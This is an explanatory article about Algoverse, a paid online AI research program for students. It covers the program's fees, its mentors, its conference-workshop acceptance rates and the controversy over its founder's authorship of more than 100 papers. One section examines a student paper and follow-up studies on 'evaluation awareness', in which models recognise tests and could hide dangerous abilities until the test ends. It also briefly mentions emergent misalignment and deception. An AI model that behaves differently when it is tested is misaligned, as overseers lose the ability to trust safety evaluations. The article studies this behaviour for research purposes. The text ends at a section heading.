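# Algoverse: a paid AI research program for students and its free AI safety fellowship

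## How the paid program began, how it works and what it costs

Algoverse is a company that runs the AI Research Program, a 12-week online course for high school students, university students and working professionals. Participants pay a fee and work in small teams under a mentor to write a research paper on artificial intelligence (AI). The company also runs a separate AI Safety Fellowship, which is free for participants because philanthropic organisations fund it.

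The paid program is easy to confuse with the free fellowship. In 2026 a newcomer to the field found Algoverse in a list of AI safety programs on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, and was surprised to find a paid course. Kevin Zhu, Algoverse's founder, replied that the listing was for the free fellowship. He added, without giving a figure, that "a large fraction" of the research in the paid program is also about safety, since many students arrive with a general interest in AI and the staff can often steer them toward safety.

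AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems, for example by testing, interpreting or correcting them. The developer Anthropic runs its own fellowship, whose list of topics gives an idea of what specialists mean by the term. The list includes scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check), AI control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its operators), model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what a network computes internally). Some of the Algoverse students' papers are plainly on other subjects. The company's page for applicants, *AI Research Program*, features one on making image-recognition networks faster and another on getting more accurate answers from language models. It also features work on skin-tone bias in a dermatology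 model, which does concern harm from AI but doesn't fit easily among Anthropic's topics. Whether that work counts as safety research depends on how broadly one uses the term.

### How AI researchers publish

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. Two of the most prestigious conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), both held once a year.

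A paper gets into either one through peer review. The authors submit a finished manuscript, normally with their names removed. Several researchers from the same field score it and write their objections, and the authors reply. A more senior reviewer, the area chair, considers the reviews and replies and recommends whether to accept the paper. Accepted papers make up the main track and appear in the conference's proceedings.

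Workshops are smaller meetings on a single theme that run alongside the main conference. SFU (2024), the computing school of Simon Fraser University in Canada, describes them as the less formal part of NeurIPS. Researchers apply to the conference to run one. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they had picked 56 workshops from 204 proposals. The conference chooses the workshops, but each workshop's organisers recruit their own reviewers and set their own standard for papers, usually a lower one than the main track's. Most workshops also leave their papers out of the formal proceedings, so authors can show early work there and later submit a fuller version elsewhere.

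A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online before peer review or without it. A paper can be both a preprint and a workshop paper. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, the 2026 LessWrong guide that prompted the exchange with Zhu, ranks preprints as least helpful to a career, accepted conference papers as more helpful, and papers at top conferences as most helpful. It ranks workshop papers below main-track papers.

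NeurIPS also had a separate track for high school students in 2024. Its *Call for High School Projects* (2024) invited them to submit papers on machine learning for social impact.

### From coding camps to research papers

Algoverse has also done business as Algoverse Coding Academy, a school for children in Palo Alto, California. ActivityHero's *Algoverse Coding Academy*, a listing on a booking site for children's activities, offers half-day coding camps for grades 3 to 5 and summer courses in Python and machine learning for grades 6 to 12, with a promise that the summer courses would "boost your college application". MapQuest's *Algoverse Coding Academy* lists both bootcamps and AI research programs. The listings are consistent with a coding school that added research later, but neither is dated, so that order is a guess.

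The *Roadmap* gives 2023 as the research program's starting year but cites no source. Algoverse's own dated news begins somewhat later and is consistent with that date. On June 28, 2024, Algoverse (2024) announced that a few alumni of the program would work with graduate researchers at the University of Michigan on language-model agents that can use the web. If the course already lasted 12 weeks, those alumni must have started it by early April 2024.

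The first dated acceptance came ten days after that announcement. In *Congratulations to Dharunish for the acceptance of his paper to ACL SRW* (2024), Algoverse congratulated a high school student whose paper was accepted to the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose annual meeting is a leading conference on language technology. That autumn, the company announced a paper in the NeurIPS high school track in Algoverse's *Congratulations to our students for their acceptance to NeurIPS High School Track* (2024). A month later, six Algoverse teams had papers accepted to NeurIPS workshops (2024).

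Zhu is one of the program's directors. He writes in his biography on the Algoverse staff page that he taught more than 3,000 students at the University of California, Berkeley, as a lecturer and head teaching assistant, mainly in algorithms. He then worked as a software engineer at Palantir and several startups, and did machine learning research at the trading firm Citadel, at Goldman Sachs and in a Berkeley laboratory.

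### The twelve weeks

Applicants fill in an online form. According to Borderless' *Algoverse AI Research*, an entry in a directory of student programs, it takes about five minutes and asks for academic background, short essays on research interests and a resume. Staff review applications as they come in. Over the winter of 2025-26, Algoverse's site showed at least four successive deadlines for spring 2026, from December 7 to an extended one on February 10. The course's three spring start dates may partly explain this, but the earlier deadlines did not close admissions.

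The program is open worldwide to high school students, undergraduates and people working in industry. Borderless says applicants need some Python programming experience. They do not seem to need much else, since Algoverse quotes a former student who recalls having done no research and knowing nothing about AI development beforehand. Algoverse does not give an admission rate on its program page.

The company scheduled seven sessions for 2026, three starting between January and March and four between May and July. All four summer sessions overlapped from mid-July to mid-August. Each week has two meetings and optional office hours, and Algoverse tells students to expect five to ten hours of work. In spring, one of the meetings was a 90-minute Sunday lecture. Students describe the early lectures as an introduction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

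Each student joins a team of three or four with its own mentor. The team first reviews published papers to learn what others have tried and where they stopped, then draws its research question from that reading. The mentor helps the team settle on a proposal that is new and small enough to finish. On the program page, one college student says their team read several papers on language models and noticed a shortage of efficient remedies for the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, in which a model tends to overlook information in the middle of a long text. That became their topic, and the paper went to a student workshop.

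Then the students write code and run experiments, again with the mentor's help when something breaks. For example, the high school student's 2024 workshop paper proposed a new way of prompting a language model, in which the model analyses a question before trying to answer it. The student compared this prompt with established ones on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using standard collections of arithmetic and commonsense questions. The new prompt beat the others with both models on two of the arithmetic collections, and it came first or second in 75% of all the tests. A study like this needs only access to existing models, some code to score the answers, and care in making the comparison fair. Other teams train models, which takes more computing power and skill.

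In the last part of the program, the team drafts and submits a manuscript. An Instagram advertisement that Algoverse commissioned, reproduced on Gondola, describes the 12 weeks in much the same order and promises weekly mentorship throughout. The course ends roughly at submission, but reviews can take weeks or months to arrive, and somebody then has to answer them, revise the paper and present it. During this period, Algoverse offers help from mentors over Slack, a messaging service, "whenever they are available".

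At five to ten hours a week, a student works 60 to 120 hours over the 12-week course, so a team of three or four works 180 to 480 hours in total. The upper figure is what one full-time researcher works in 12 weeks. The students' training also has to fit into these hours. If the 90-minute lecture takes place every week, it takes up about 18 hours of each student's time.

### Who the mentors are

Algoverse's staff page lists nine people. Zhu and Sunishchal Dev are program directors, and the other seven have the title of principal investigator, which universities normally give to the scientist who leads a laboratory or a grant. The table shows the posts of everyone except Zhu, as Algoverse presented them in February 2026.

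| Name | Title at Algoverse | Current post | Earlier posts include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasu Sharma | Principal investigator | Research scientist lead, Meta | Amazon, Citadel |
| Vivek Verma | Principal investigator | Researcher, OpenAI | None listed |
| Sean O'Brien | Principal investigator | PhD researcher, UC San Diego | Meta, Berkeley |
| Kevin Han | Principal investigator | PhD researcher, Carnegie Mellon | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, JPMorgan Chase |
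| Celine Lee | Principal investigator | PhD candidate, Cornell | IBM, Intel, VMware |
| Sunishchal Dev | Program director | Policy fellow, RAND | Data science and consulting |
| Shi Feng | Principal investigator | Assistant professor, George Washington University | New York University, University of Chicago, Salesforce, Microsoft |
| Callum McDougall | Principal investigator | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, Jane Street, IMC Trading |

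Some of these entries may be out of date. For instance, Sharma's biography still described him as preparing the release of Llama 4, a Meta language model that came out in April 2025.

Three of the eight work mainly on AI safety. Dev evaluates whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Feng leads a university group that studies deception and sabotage by AI systems, and McDougall does interpretability research. The others have backgrounds in computer vision, language models, code generation and materials science, which suits a general course on AI research. Algoverse does not divide the page between the paid program and the fellowship, so a paying student cannot tell from it which of these people are involved with the paid teams.

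Algoverse's advertising describes its mentors' employers less precisely than its staff biographies do. In late 2025 its home page offered mentorship from researchers "at" five institutions and showed the logos of DeepMind, Meta, Stanford, Anthropic and Berkeley. Of these, only DeepMind and Meta are current employers of any of the nine people on the staff page. McDougall used to work at Anthropic, several of the staff studied or taught at Berkeley, and none of the biographies mentions Stanford. Team mentors who are not on the page may work at the other three.

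Algoverse must have mentors beyond the nine listed on its page. Algoverse (2025) counted 60 student papers at a single year's NeurIPS, which is more than six for each of the nine, most of whom have full-time research jobs or doctorates to finish. Two participants in the dermatology project also credit a mentor called Ben, but the page lists no one by that name. Other students do seem to have worked directly with senior staff. One high school student thanks "Kevin and Sean", presumably Zhu and O'Brien, for answering questions at nearly any hour.

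Algoverse does not say who will spend time with each team or how much, which is what an applicant would most want to know. The staff page does not specify how many teams a principal investigator oversees, how often the investigator meets them, or what qualifications a team mentor must have. Based on what the company has published, a student might talk every week to a researcher from a leading laboratory, or might work with a less experienced mentor and have little contact with the principal investigator named on the paper.

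### What it costs

Algoverse charged $3,325 per student for the 2026 sessions, the last of which ended on October 4. The news site Futurism reported the same figure. The fee covers computing power, which matters to teams that have to rent graphics processors to train a model. Algoverse lists no other covered expenses and does not mention conference registration or travel on the program page.

The fee works out to between about $28 and $55 an hour over the 60 to 120 hours a student puts in. No mentor is present for much of that time, so the figure isn't comparable to a tutoring rate. Assuming that the weekly lecture is one of the two meetings and that the other, with the mentor, lasts an hour, scheduled contact totals roughly 30 hours, at about $111 an hour. The student shares all of those hours with teammates or a whole class.

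At full price, a team of three pays $9,975 and a team of four pays $13,300. Algoverse offers scholarships to "exceptional applicants" who cannot afford the fee, but does not give their size or number. Zhu writes that the aid is substantial and has helped students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. He justifies the fee by saying that mentorship, advising and computing cost money, and compares it to tuition for a master's degree on a smaller scale.

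Zhu also says that the program costs "a fraction" of what others charge, citing Veritas AI, which sells online AI courses to school students. This is true of only some Veritas courses. *Veritas AI 2026 Programmes Fees*, published by Immerse Education, a competitor of Veritas, lists prices from $2,290 to $7,900. Algoverse charges about 42% of the highest price and about $1,000 more than the lowest. Veritas also offers financial aid, which covers full tuition for some students.

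The Veritas AI Fellowship is the closest match to Algoverse's course, though each student there has their own mentor. According to Lumiere Education, which also sells research programs to students, Veritas follows a similar sequence: students spend several weeks choosing a topic, then work on the data, then do the project itself. They submit the finished work to a high school or college-level journal or to a competition, while Algoverse's teams submit to workshops and conferences where professional researchers also compete. Algoverse may well cost a family less, but it collects more per mentor, since even three students paying the full fee bring in more for one team than Veritas charges for its most expensive course.

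## What students published in 2024 and 2025, and what the acceptance rates mean

Algoverse's students had seven papers at NeurIPS in 2024 and, by the company's count, 60 in 2025. These came from the paid program, because the free fellowship began only in the winter of 2025-26.

Six of the seven 2024 papers were workshop papers. Algoverse names 23 student authors for them, including one who worked alone on machine translation for Indonesian languages. The other five covered checking claims across languages, faster image-recognition networks, mathematical reasoning, demographic bias in medical diagnosis, and morally ambiguous questions. Only the last two have much to do with harm from AI, and they are safety research only in a broad sense.

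The seventh paper, in the High School Track, introduced AAVENUE, a set of test questions for measuring how language models treat African American Vernacular English. Algoverse reported that NeurIPS chose 20 of the track's 335 entries, or 6%, though the company rounds this to 5%. The competition was hard to win, but all the entrants were in high school, so the rate isn't comparable to those of tracks where professional researchers compete. By December 2024, according to Algoverse (2024), outside papers had cited four of the student papers, including AAVENUE.

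Five more papers followed in March 2025 at workshops of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference. Algoverse (2025) notes that one of them, a fairness benchmark covering several dialects, later got into the *Findings* of EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. *Findings* is a peer-reviewed volume for sound papers that were not selected for the main conference, and it usually has higher standards than a workshop.

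### The 60 papers of 2025

In Algoverse's announcement of October 27, 2025, Zhu wrote that NeurIPS had accepted 60 "unique papers" by 230 students, with more decisions to come. He credited the growth to deeper mentorship, tighter processes and higher standards. The program must also have become much larger, because the two 2024 cohorts with published results had a total of 42 teams, which at one paper per team could have produced at most 42 papers.

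The list below the announcement has 63 entries under 24 headings. Nine papers appear under two workshops each, which leaves 54 distinct titles. The nine are *A Few Bad Neurons*, *Cross-Lingual Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems*, *Extending AutoCompressors*, *GUARD*, *Scratchpad Thinking*, *Shared Parameter Subspaces*, *StealthEval* and *When Less is More*.

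Zhu called the list "ongoing", and it seems incomplete. It leaves out four NeurIPS 2025 workshop papers that Zhu coauthored, all from the Responsible FM workshop. Chaudhary, a research mentor at Algoverse, lists them on his website. Adding them brings the total to 58, so the figure of 60 is plausible.

None of the 24 headings mentions the main track, so as far as the list shows, all of the papers were workshop papers. A newcomer could easily miss this. The headline of the 2024 announcement included "workshops", but in 2025 Zhu wrote that the papers "have been accepted to NeurIPS 2025" and described the conference as the most prestigious in the field. The word "workshop" appears only in one of the headings. Four papers are labeled "Spotlight", and one of these is also labeled "Oral". These are distinctions within a workshop and don't mean that a paper was a main-track spotlight or oral.

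The 2025 papers focus much more on AI safety than the 2024 papers do. Judging by titles alone, about 18 of the 54, or a third, address problems such as deception, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) or harmful behaviour that survives safety training. Including general work on how models compute their answers raises the count to about 25, a little under half. The other papers cover a wide range of topics, including riddle generation and self-driving cars in rural areas.

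### What a 70% team acceptance rate means

Algoverse advertises team acceptance rates of 68% for fall 2024 (15 of 22 teams) and 70% for winter 2024 (14 of 20). Just above these figures on its home page, Algoverse gives a typical acceptance rate of 30-50% at top conferences "for submissions from established research institutions" and describes its teams' results as comparable. A reader could conclude from these numbers that Algoverse's students do better than professional researchers.

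But the two rates count different things. A conference's rate is the share of submissions it accepts. Algoverse's is the share of teams that got a paper in, and a team can try more than once. If each submission has a chance *p* of acceptance and a team makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 45% and two attempts, this gives 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. Teams that submit twice would therefore reach a team rate of about 70% if their submissions did about as well as those in Algoverse's comparison. With three attempts, a 33% chance per submission would give the same rate.

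The formula generously assumes that the outcomes of separate submissions are independent. Two sets of reviewers who read the same weak paper will often both reject it, so a second attempt usually helps less than the formula implies. But a team may improve its odds by revising its paper after the first reviews. Algoverse does not publish the number of submissions per team, so nobody outside the company can work out the real acceptance rate per submission. Teams clearly do make multiple attempts often, though. The dialect benchmark got into three venues, AAVENUE got into two, and nine of the 2025 papers each got into two NeurIPS workshops.

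The choice of venue to compare against probably matters more than the arithmetic. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, relays a main-track acceptance rate of 24.52% for NeurIPS 2025, out of 21,575 submissions. That rate covers all submitters, so it doesn't refute Algoverse's unsourced figure of 30-50% for established institutions. Algoverse's teams have mostly published at workshops, so the useful comparison would be with other people's submissions to the same workshops.

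The cohorts are also small, with 29 successful teams out of 42 in total, and chance alone could easily move the rate for a cohort of 20 by ten percentage points in either direction. Algoverse does not say on the page whether the totals include teams that broke up or never submitted. Shortly before its December 7, 2025 application deadline, it still listed the spring and summer 2025 results as pending, even though it had announced the 60 NeurIPS papers in October. The advertised rates therefore predate most of the program's growth.

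### A paper on whether models can recognise a test

Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Other researchers have since tested the main claim of one of the 2025 safety papers, which is a better check.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examines whether larger models are better at telling a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Safety tests are informative only if models behave the same way outside them, and a model that recognised a test could hide a dangerous ability until the test was over. Jord Nguyen and colleagues had already found signs of evaluation awareness inside one model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

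A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. The team took a set of 203 contrasting examples from Nguyen's group, some with the marks of a test and others resembling ordinary use, and recorded the activations at every layer. Then they averaged the activations for each kind and took the difference:

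*v* = (mean for tests − mean for ordinary use) / length of that difference

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space from "ordinary use" toward "test". This kind of detector is called a linear probe. To try it out, the team ran 400 other prompts through each model, measured how far the activations pointed along *v* at each word, and averaged those values to get one score per prompt.

The team graded each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A probe that separates the two groups well but ranks them backwards scores far below 0.5, so the team used the distance from 0.5 in either direction. They kept the best layer for each model and plotted its result against model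 size.

Larger models tended to have higher values. Chaudhary and colleagues described the trend as a power law, in which the value grows in proportion to the model's size raised to a fixed power. They suggested using it to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models.

There are several reasons to doubt this. The main text includes a smoothed trend line but no exponent or measure of how well a power law fits. The distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must stop holding at some model size. The team also chose each model's best layer using the same 400 prompts they used to report its result. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to score well by luck. This effect is probably small with 400 prompts, but it biases the results toward the finding.

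The choice of models is a bigger problem. The team left the Qwen family out of the main analysis, saying that its models may have seen test material during training. They report in the appendix that Qwen does not show the expected rise with size. They kept Gemma 3, but the largest of its five sizes departed from the family's pattern in the layer-by-layer plot. They also found that one model's AUROC changed substantially with its prompt template.

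The team never measured deception or any other behaviour. A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but the model may not use that information.

### What later researchers found

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tests the power law directly. Manek used the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. He also asked each model whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use, a question that guessing would get right half the time.

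| Model family | Parameters (billions) | AUROC at best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
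| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Within Qwen the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers, while within Gemma it falls steadily. The highest value belongs to a one-billion-parameter model that did no better than guessing when asked directly and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. Manek also tested the suspicion behind leaving out Qwen, that it had memorised the test questions. He gave the models the first 60% of each question to complete, and he measured how predictable the questions were to them. Neither check found signs of memorisation in Qwen or any other family.

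This is strong evidence against a power law that holds for all model families. Manek's models differed from the Algoverse team's, though. He used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 where they had used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and his largest model had 32 billion parameters. Manek says the earlier study typically had one or two sizes per family, which is a little unfair given its five Gemma models.

A weaker version of the claim may still be true. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 models read conversations and judge whether each was a test. The AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. The Algoverse team could not have seen the effect of instruction tuning because they used only instruction-tuned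 models. When Nayan and colleagues separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, the best model reached an AUROC of just 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at spotting tests were responding mostly to format.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites the Algoverse paper for the idea that evaluation awareness grows with model size, as a reason to study it further. In all six models studied, a probe could tell tests from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7, but its scores had almost no relation to what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model suspected a test. Still, adding the probe's direction to a model's activations made signs of suspicion more common in its responses.

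The Algoverse team picked a question that other researchers found worth pursuing, and drew too strong a conclusion. The result is respectable for a workshop paper but a poor basis for forecasting how future models will behave.

### Who led the work

The evaluation-awareness paper has nine authors, who all give Algoverse as their affiliation. It lists the first, Maheep Chaudhary, as project lead. According to his website, he has a master's degree in AI, was a research intern at Oxford, and joined Algoverse in June 2025. He also marks himself there as the lead on six NeurIPS 2025 workshop papers. He isn't one of the nine people on Algoverse's staff page, so his background gives some idea of who the company's unlisted mentors are.

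Ian Su and Nikhil Hooda come next, marked as equal contributors, followed by Nishith Shankar and Julia Tan. These four are probably the student team, though the paper does not identify the students. The last four authors are Zhu, Ashwinee Panda, Ryan Lagasse and Vasu Sharma. In machine learning the first author has usually done the most work, so this looks like a mentor's project that students helped carry out.

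Students seem to have had a larger role in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, the paper with both a Spotlight and an Oral label. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated ones. As the title indicates, the question is whether different narrow tasks change a model's parameters in overlapping ways. If they do, a single remedy might work against several kinds of bad training data.

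Algoverse lists three student authors for this paper: Daniel Aarao Reis Arturi, Eric Zhang and Andrew Adrian Ansah. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites it with the full author list, which has the students first, followed by Zhu, Panda and Aishwarya Balwani. By the usual convention, this order means that Arturi led the work and the last three supervised or advised. Algoverse's announcement leaves out senior coauthors throughout, which makes the papers look more like the students' unaided work than they were.

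### The PaperBench claim

In April 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that OpenAI had chosen a student paper, *Semantic Self-Consistency*, as one of "20 state-of-the-art AI research papers" in PaperBench. The paper had appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on mathematical reasoning.

PaperBench tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research. A system gets a paper, writes the code for the paper's experiments from scratch, and earns points against a detailed marking scheme. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) lists the 20 papers used, all spotlights or oral presentations from the ICML 2024 main conference, and *Semantic Self-Consistency* is not among them.

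The claim does have some basis. Besides the 20 papers, Starace and colleagues released two from NeurIPS 2024 workshops as a development set, for trying out systems before the real test. They also thank Tim Knappe, the student paper's first author, for helping to write the marking schemes. *Semantic Self-Consistency* is therefore almost certainly one of the development papers. The version of *PaperBench* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, keeps the same division, with 20 papers for reported results and, by then, three for development.

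A student did work with OpenAI on the benchmark, and the work was serious, since each marking scheme took many tens of hours to prepare. But Algoverse placed the paper in the wrong group, and its home page still had the claim in late 2025.

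## The 2025 criticism of the founder's name on more than 100 papers

In November 2025 Hany Farid, then a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, complained on LinkedIn about a researcher who claimed to have worked on more than 100 technical papers in a year. Farid wrote that he himself could not carefully read that many. In early December, during NeurIPS in San Diego, The Guardian published an interview with him, and the press identified the researcher as Zhu. Landymore summarised the interview for Futurism in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*. Zhu claimed 113 papers for the year, 89 of them at NeurIPS, and many of his coauthors were Algoverse students.

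Farid works on digital forensics and misinformation, and Dartmouth now lists him on its faculty (*Professor Hany Farid*). Zhu had recently finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley.

The story resurfaced in February, when General (2026) noted in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* that Zhu's LinkedIn profile advertised "100+ top conference papers in the past year". That description is generous, since the NeurIPS papers on Algoverse's October list all seem to be workshop papers. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology, has 18 entries for Zhu in 2025, 13 of them from workshops. At least one paper, *NovelHopQA*, which tests how well models answer questions about long excerpts from novels, appeared in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference.

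### How many papers there were

Algoverse had announced 60 NeurIPS papers on October 27, less than six weeks before the figure of 89 appeared. The two articles contain no explanation for the difference, and Algoverse hasn't given one. Algoverse had said it expected more acceptances, and Zhu may have coauthored papers without Algoverse students. Algoverse also counted "unique" papers, while the figure of 89 may include a paper once for each workshop that accepted it.

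A later comment on LessWrong allows a rough check of this. The commenter counted 10 papers with Zhu's name at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop abbreviated "ER". Algoverse's October list has seven papers under "Entity Reasoning", which is probably the same workshop. If the list was short by the same proportion throughout, the full count would be 90 instead of 63. One workshop is weak evidence, and the close match between 90 and 89 is partly luck, but late additions and double listings together could plausibly account for the figure of 89.

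The total of 113 also appears to count acceptances rather than distinct papers. The 89 NeurIPS papers, 18 ACL Anthology entries and five ICLR workshop papers from March 2025 add up to 112, but some papers are counted more than once. *CoVeGAT*, a paper on checking whether citations support a claim, is in two workshop proceedings, and *DecepBench* and *ERGO* are both on the NeurIPS list and in the Anthology. Removing repeats at the rate found in the October list leaves roughly 95 distinct papers, or about one every four days.

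### Farid's charges

Farid said that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to the papers. His case rests on arithmetic, since 113 papers a year is one every 3.2 days. A person who worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else would have less than 18 hours for each, and Zhu was also running a company. General adds that the subjects are far apart, from finding nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa to evaluating skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects, and cites unnamed researchers who say each needs specialised knowledge and data. (The Indonesian work seems to be a 2024 paper, so it probably isn't part of the 113.)

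These numbers rule out Zhu having done much of the research himself, but he could have supervised it. If he spent four hours on each team's proposal and another four on its draft, 113 papers would take 904 hours, less than half a working year. Those eight hours would be only 2% to 4% of the 180 to 480 hours that a student team puts in over the course. Whether the criticism is fair depends largely on whether this kind of supervision is enough to make someone an author.

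Farid also said he was fairly convinced that "the whole thing, top to bottom, is just vibe coding", a term for building software quickly by having AI write it. This is the weakest of his charges as reported, because neither article mentions an Algoverse paper with an invented reference, code that doesn't run or a result that someone failed to reproduce. Landymore describes fabricated citations and an absurd AI-generated diagram in other people's papers, but nothing comparable in Zhu's. Manek's retest of the evaluation-awareness paper contradicted its main claim, but the fault was an overconfident conclusion, which researchers also draw without AI.

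Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that AI had written the papers when asked. He said his teams used reference managers, spellcheckers and sometimes language models "for copy-editing or improving clarity". He did not mention code, which is what "vibe coding" refers to. It is also hard to see how he could vouch for the habits of 230 student authors.

The third complaint was about the whole field. Farid called AI research a "frenzy", said he now advises students against entering it, and argued that an ordinary reader has no chance of following the literature. This complaint has better evidence than the earlier ones. NeurIPS received fewer than 10,000 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025, and it now relies on PhD students to help review them. But most of that growth has nothing to do with Algoverse, and Landymore goes too far in writing that the volume is "thanks to people like Zhu".

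### What makes someone an author

In 2026, Zhu replied on LessWrong that reviewers had held his teams' submissions to the same standard as everyone else's. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about the papers' quality, though only to the extent that meeting a workshop's standard shows quality. It doesn't address doubts about authorship, because reviewers usually can't see the names on a paper or judge who did what.

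Neither Landymore nor General includes any account from Zhu of his work on each paper. In the same comment, he called the Guardian article misleading and offered to say more. Another user asked him to, but the thread contains no reply.

The best-known authorship standard comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). A blog post, *Prolific authors and why they’re a problem* (2026), quotes its four conditions, all of which an author must meet:

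1. a substantial contribution to designing the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. writing the paper or reviewing its content critically;
3. approving the final version;
4. accepting responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of every part.

A director who reshaped each proposal and read each draft closely could meet the second and third conditions, and perhaps the first. The fourth is much harder, because it requires being ready to investigate a problem in any experiment across about 95 papers. Raising the money or running the organisation doesn't count. According to the post, nobody who publishes more than a paper a day can honestly meet all four conditions, though Zhu's rate was less than a third of that.

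These rules are for medical journals, and machine learning conferences are vaguer. In its 2026 handbook for the main track, NeurIPS (2026) doesn't define authorship or limit how many papers an author may submit, but it makes authors responsible for all of a paper's text, figures and references. They don't have to document help with editing or basic coding, so the uses of language models that Zhu described would be allowed.

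Zhu's defenders could also cite the custom of listing the head of a laboratory as last author. Levenstein Lab's *Authorship Guidelines*, for example, reserve that place for the senior supervisor. Heads of large laboratories accumulate many publications this way. According to the blog post's count from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, 361 people published more than 100 papers in a year, so Zhu's total is extreme but not unique.

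The custom only partly explains Zhu's authorship. He is the last author on eight of his 18 Anthology entries for 2025. Sean O'Brien is last on five, Sunishchal Dev on two, and three other people on one each. Algoverse also gives O'Brien the title of principal investigator, while Zhu is a program director. Where O'Brien or another senior researcher is already listed in the supervisor's place, the custom doesn't explain why Zhu is listed too. He may have given useful advice on those papers, but that would need evidence for each paper.

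*CoVeGAT* has two published versions with the same title, abstract and five apparent students. Besides the students, one version lists Vasu Sharma, O'Brien and Zhu, while the other lists only Zhu. Sharma and O'Brien may have helped with just one version. Otherwise, one of the author lists is wrong, which would suggest that Algoverse was fairly casual about senior authorship.

The commenter who counted the ER papers also told Zhu that "the Algoverse rules say it's optional to list you as an author". The comment doesn't quote the rule, and neither Algoverse's staff page nor its NeurIPS announcement includes one. Zhu's own publication list can't confirm it, because a paper that left him off wouldn't be on the list. If the rule exists, Zhu doesn't demand credit as a condition of the course. But the rule would conflict with the ICMJE's approach, under which authorship depends on what a person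 contributed, not on whether the other authors choose to list them. A high school student might also hesitate to leave out the program's director.

### Whether Algoverse is a "rounding error"

Zhu agreed on LessWrong that the flood of submissions was a real problem, but called Algoverse's papers "a rounding error within it". In the comments on *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, the commenter replied that Zhu's name was on 10 of the 223 papers (4.5%) at the ER workshop. The commenter also asked whether it wasn't awkward to agree that something needs fixing "while turning it into a business".

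The size of Algoverse's share depends on the denominator:

| Comparison | Share | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 223 papers at the ER workshop | 4.5% | One workshop, and one where Algoverse was unusually active |
| 89 papers against about 21,500 NeurIPS submissions | 0.4% | The total excludes workshop papers, and it counts submissions rather than acceptances |

Zhu's 89 papers should instead be compared with all the papers at that year's NeurIPS workshops. NeurIPS chose 56 workshops in 2024. If there were about as many in 2025, with an average of 100 to 223 papers in each, Zhu's papers would be roughly 0.7% to 1.6% of the total. That is a small share, though 89 papers is a lot for one person.

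Reviewers also have to read the papers they reject. Algoverse's advertised team results would require 33% to 45% of submissions to be accepted if teams made two or three attempts. At those rates, its 89 acceptances would have taken about 200 to 270 submissions. With three reviewers each, those submissions would have needed 600 to 800 reviews, mostly by volunteers. This would add little to the conference's total reviewing load, but the organisers of a workshop that received a dozen or more Algoverse papers would probably notice. Zhu's phrase is therefore misleading about the workshops where his students mostly publish, though it is fair for the main conference.

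### Conference rules in 2026

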